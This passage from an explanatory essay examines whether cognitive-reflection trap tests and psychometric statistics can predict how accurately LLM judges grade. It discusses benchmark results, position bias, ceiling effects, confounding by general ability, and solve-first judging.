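| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The large Qwen model has about 19 times as many parameters as the small one and would almost certainly beat it on most general tests. The large model was 21 points better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM, and it did slightly worse on the Judge's Verdict questions, though that difference could be chance. A set of trap tests that ranked the large model higher would therefore have predicted the better judge only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

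The original *Judge's Verdict* study (2025) compared 54 AI judges with human raters. Meta's Llama-3-70B had the highest correlation with the raters, at 0.880, ahead of OpenAI's much newer GPT-4.5 (0.874) and GPT-4.1 (0.862). These models are all old now, and the differences are too small to show that Llama was the better judge. But the results also don't suggest that the more capable models graded better on that task.

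Yang and colleagues report a strong link between a bias measure and accuracy. Across eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar correlated at −0.957 with how often a judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Part of this link is automatic, because a judge that changes its verdict after a swap must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that does this on 32% of pairs therefore can't average more than 84% accuracy over both orders. The eight judges also came from only two model families. The result shows that unstable judges are inaccurate on the same questions, but it gives little evidence on whether a separate test could have identified them.

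Judge benchmarks are also cheap to run, which weakens the case for substituting trap tests. At Subramanian's list prices, judging JudgeBench's 350 pairs in both orders would cost about $9 with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 20 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5. Labelling answers from the developer's own task is the expensive part, and no public benchmark provides those labels.

### Ceilings, short tests and a common cause

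Even a well-designed study would have trouble with current models, because most of them would probably score close to 100% on ordinary CRT items. GPT-4 solved 96% of Hagendorff and colleagues' 150 items back in 2023. For a model that gets 98% on 150 items, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02/150) = 0.022,

or about 2 percentage points. The test can't reliably separate this model from one that scores 97% or 99%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 98% and 99%, a tester would need to give each model about 2,300 items.

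Bunched scores also hide real relationships. Suppose the models' true success rates on the battery have a standard deviation of 1 point, while the chance error in each score has a standard deviation of 1.14 points, as in this example. Only 43% of the variation in scores is then real, and a true correlation of 0.6 with grading accuracy would appear as

0.6 × √0.43 = 0.39.

The study would need about 48 models to detect that, compared with 19 if measurement were perfect. Grading scores have also started to cluster. Subramanian's two reasoning judges scored 93.1% and 94.7% on JudgeBench.

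Harder traps would spread the scores out. The altered puzzles are one example, since some recent models still miss half of them. But harder items may also measure other things, such as skill in probability, and the choice of items can reverse the ranking of two models.

The original three-item CRT is worse still, because it has only four possible scores. A model that solves 90% of such items gets all three right with probability 0.9³ = 0.73, and one that solves 70% does so with probability 0.34, so a perfect score is only about twice as likely from the better model. A model that solves 37% would get a perfect score one time in 20. Asking the same three questions again doesn't help much, because a model that has memorised the answers will repeat them.

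General ability is the hardest problem, because a study can only hold it constant as well as it can measure it. Suppose trap scores and grading accuracy have nothing in common except ability, and each correlates with true ability at 0.9. They then correlate with each other at 0.81. Suppose also that chance error accounts for a fifth of the variation in the general score. That score correlates with each of the other two at 0.9 × √0.8 = 0.805, and the partial correlation comes out as

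(0.81 − 0.648)/(1 − 0.648) = 0.46.

The true value is zero, so an imperfect control can produce an apparent effect almost as large as the 0.56 for EvalBiasBench. Averaging many general tests would reduce the problem, because the average contains less chance error than any one test.

Controlling for general ability can also hide part of the effect the study is meant to measure, if the habit of checking one's work is part of what makes a model generally capable. In people, the CRT still predicted performance on other reasoning problems after Toplak and colleagues controlled for cognitive ability. Nobody knows whether it would still predict how accurately models grade after a similar control.

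### Having the judge solve the task first

A more direct check is to have the judge attempt the tasks it will later grade. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, did this with two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge made three attempts at each of four small coding tasks, and Gozel ran the resulting programs through tests that the judge never saw. The 12 attempts cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

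One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The ranges 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 should become 1 to 3, but 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 should stay separate. Opus solved this task in one of three attempts, and in its own answers it made variants of the mistake of joining ranges that don't touch. Haiku solved it all three times. When they graded other programs for the task, Opus often approved faulty ones and Haiku rarely did. Another task was to read written durations and reject malformed ones. Neither judge ever solved it, and Opus approved faulty programs there too.

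The hidden-solver model predicts this result, which also shows why a general score can mislead. Opus is the stronger model overall and would probably have ranked higher on both a leaderboard and a broad trap battery, but the cheaper model was the better judge on the range task.

However, the evidence is thin. With four successes in six attempts at the range task, two equally good judges would still produce a split at least this lopsided in Haiku's favour one time in five. A judge that solves the duration task 63% of the time would fail three attempts in a row about one time in 20. Two of the four tasks were too easy to show anything about grading errors, and both judges came from one developer. Gozel says the test predicts where a judge will fail, but doesn't list these predictions among the things fixed before the experiment, so they may be explanations made after the errors were known.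 Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

Subramanian's results with reference answers support the same conclusion as the link Sun and colleagues found between solving and judging. Without a reference, the 14 decision models scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench. When GPT-5.6 supplied an answer to each question, they scored between 82.0% and 93.4%, and 11 of them were above 90%. The gap between the judges shrank when they were given an answer, so most of it seems to have come from differences in how well they could work out the right answer themselves.

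Qwen3.5-4B, a small LLM judge, also graded more accurately when it could reason first, scoring 84.0% on JudgeBench compared with 65.6% when it gave only a verdict. A solve-first test should therefore use the same reasoning settings as the grading.

The test doesn't suit every task. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction-following, Kev-4B scored 28% when Subramanian gave it a reference answer and 50% when it used a checklist. Many different answers can follow an instruction correctly, so matching one reference is weak evidence that an answer is right. A judge's own answer would be no better a standard. Even where there is a single right answer, models misjudge answers to many problems they can solve, so passing the test doesn't guarantee good grading.

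A solve-first test also needs a way to check the judge's answers. Someone who has that can usually check a sample of other models' answers too, and then measure the judge's grading directly. The solve-first test mostly saves the work of collecting those answers. It still has an advantage over a trap battery, because the judge solves the same problems it will have to grade.

### Tests and statistics borrowed from psychology

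Measurement researchers object more basically that a trap battery designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. The position paper *Position* (2025) argues that designers of psychological tests choose the items and interpret the scores using data from a particular population, so the interpretation may fail outside that population. Its example is the SAT, an American college entrance test that nobody would use to assess young children.

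In *Designing Psychometric Measures for LLMs*, Benosman (2025) lists the CRT among the human tests that researchers have applied to models. Benosman calls it unsafe to transfer these tests until someone has re-established that they are reliable (they give consistent scores) and valid (they measure what their users think they measure).

Benosman's own case study shows that reliable measures aren't always valid. GPT-4o completed three measures of racial bias while playing 500 different personalities. One measure asked for opinions directly, and the other two tested for biased associations. Repeating a measure gave almost the same scores, with correlations of 0.86 to 1.00. But the reported correlations between different measures were below 0.25, so they can't all have been good measures of one trait. These are preliminary results from a single model, and opinions and associations might reasonably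 differ. Even so, if a model gives the same CRT answers every time, that shows only that the test is reliable. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) says that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient.

In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had judges repeat each verdict 100 times and proposed measuring their consistency with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing. They acknowledge that a reliable model can be consistently wrong. For example, a judge that always approves the lure would score very well on such a measure.

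Some of these statistics may not describe the judge at all. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) examined KR-20, which measures how far the items in a test agree with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers and knew which points each one contained. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts. It was 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so the mediocre value doesn't show that the judge graded poorly.

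The number comes almost entirely from the answers. For a checklist of K points whose average correlation with one another is r, a standard version of the formula is

Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r).

Zhu's answers had K = 10 and r = 0.098, which gives 0.98/1.882 = 0.52 before any judge grades them. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 is low when all the answers are about equally good, however accurate the judge is.

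The reliability of a trap battery might likewise look excellent in a sample that runs from GPT-2 to the latest models, and poor among the latest models alone, even with the same questions. A reliability figure from a study of older models, or of people, therefore doesn't carry over to the models a developer is choosing between today.

Zhu recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with known correct ones and reporting the errors. Haiku gave answers credit for 10.4% of the points they lacked, but missed 0.1% of the points they contained. These two rates show that Haiku is too lenient, which KR-20 could not show.

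Correct verdicts are harder to get when people have to supply them. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how three studies used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries together. One of the three studies wrote its own definition of fluency and had the judge score each summary from 1 to 3. Another used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and the third didn't define fluency. If a trap score failed to predict how well a judge agreed with ratings like these, the problem could be the battery, the judge or the ratings.
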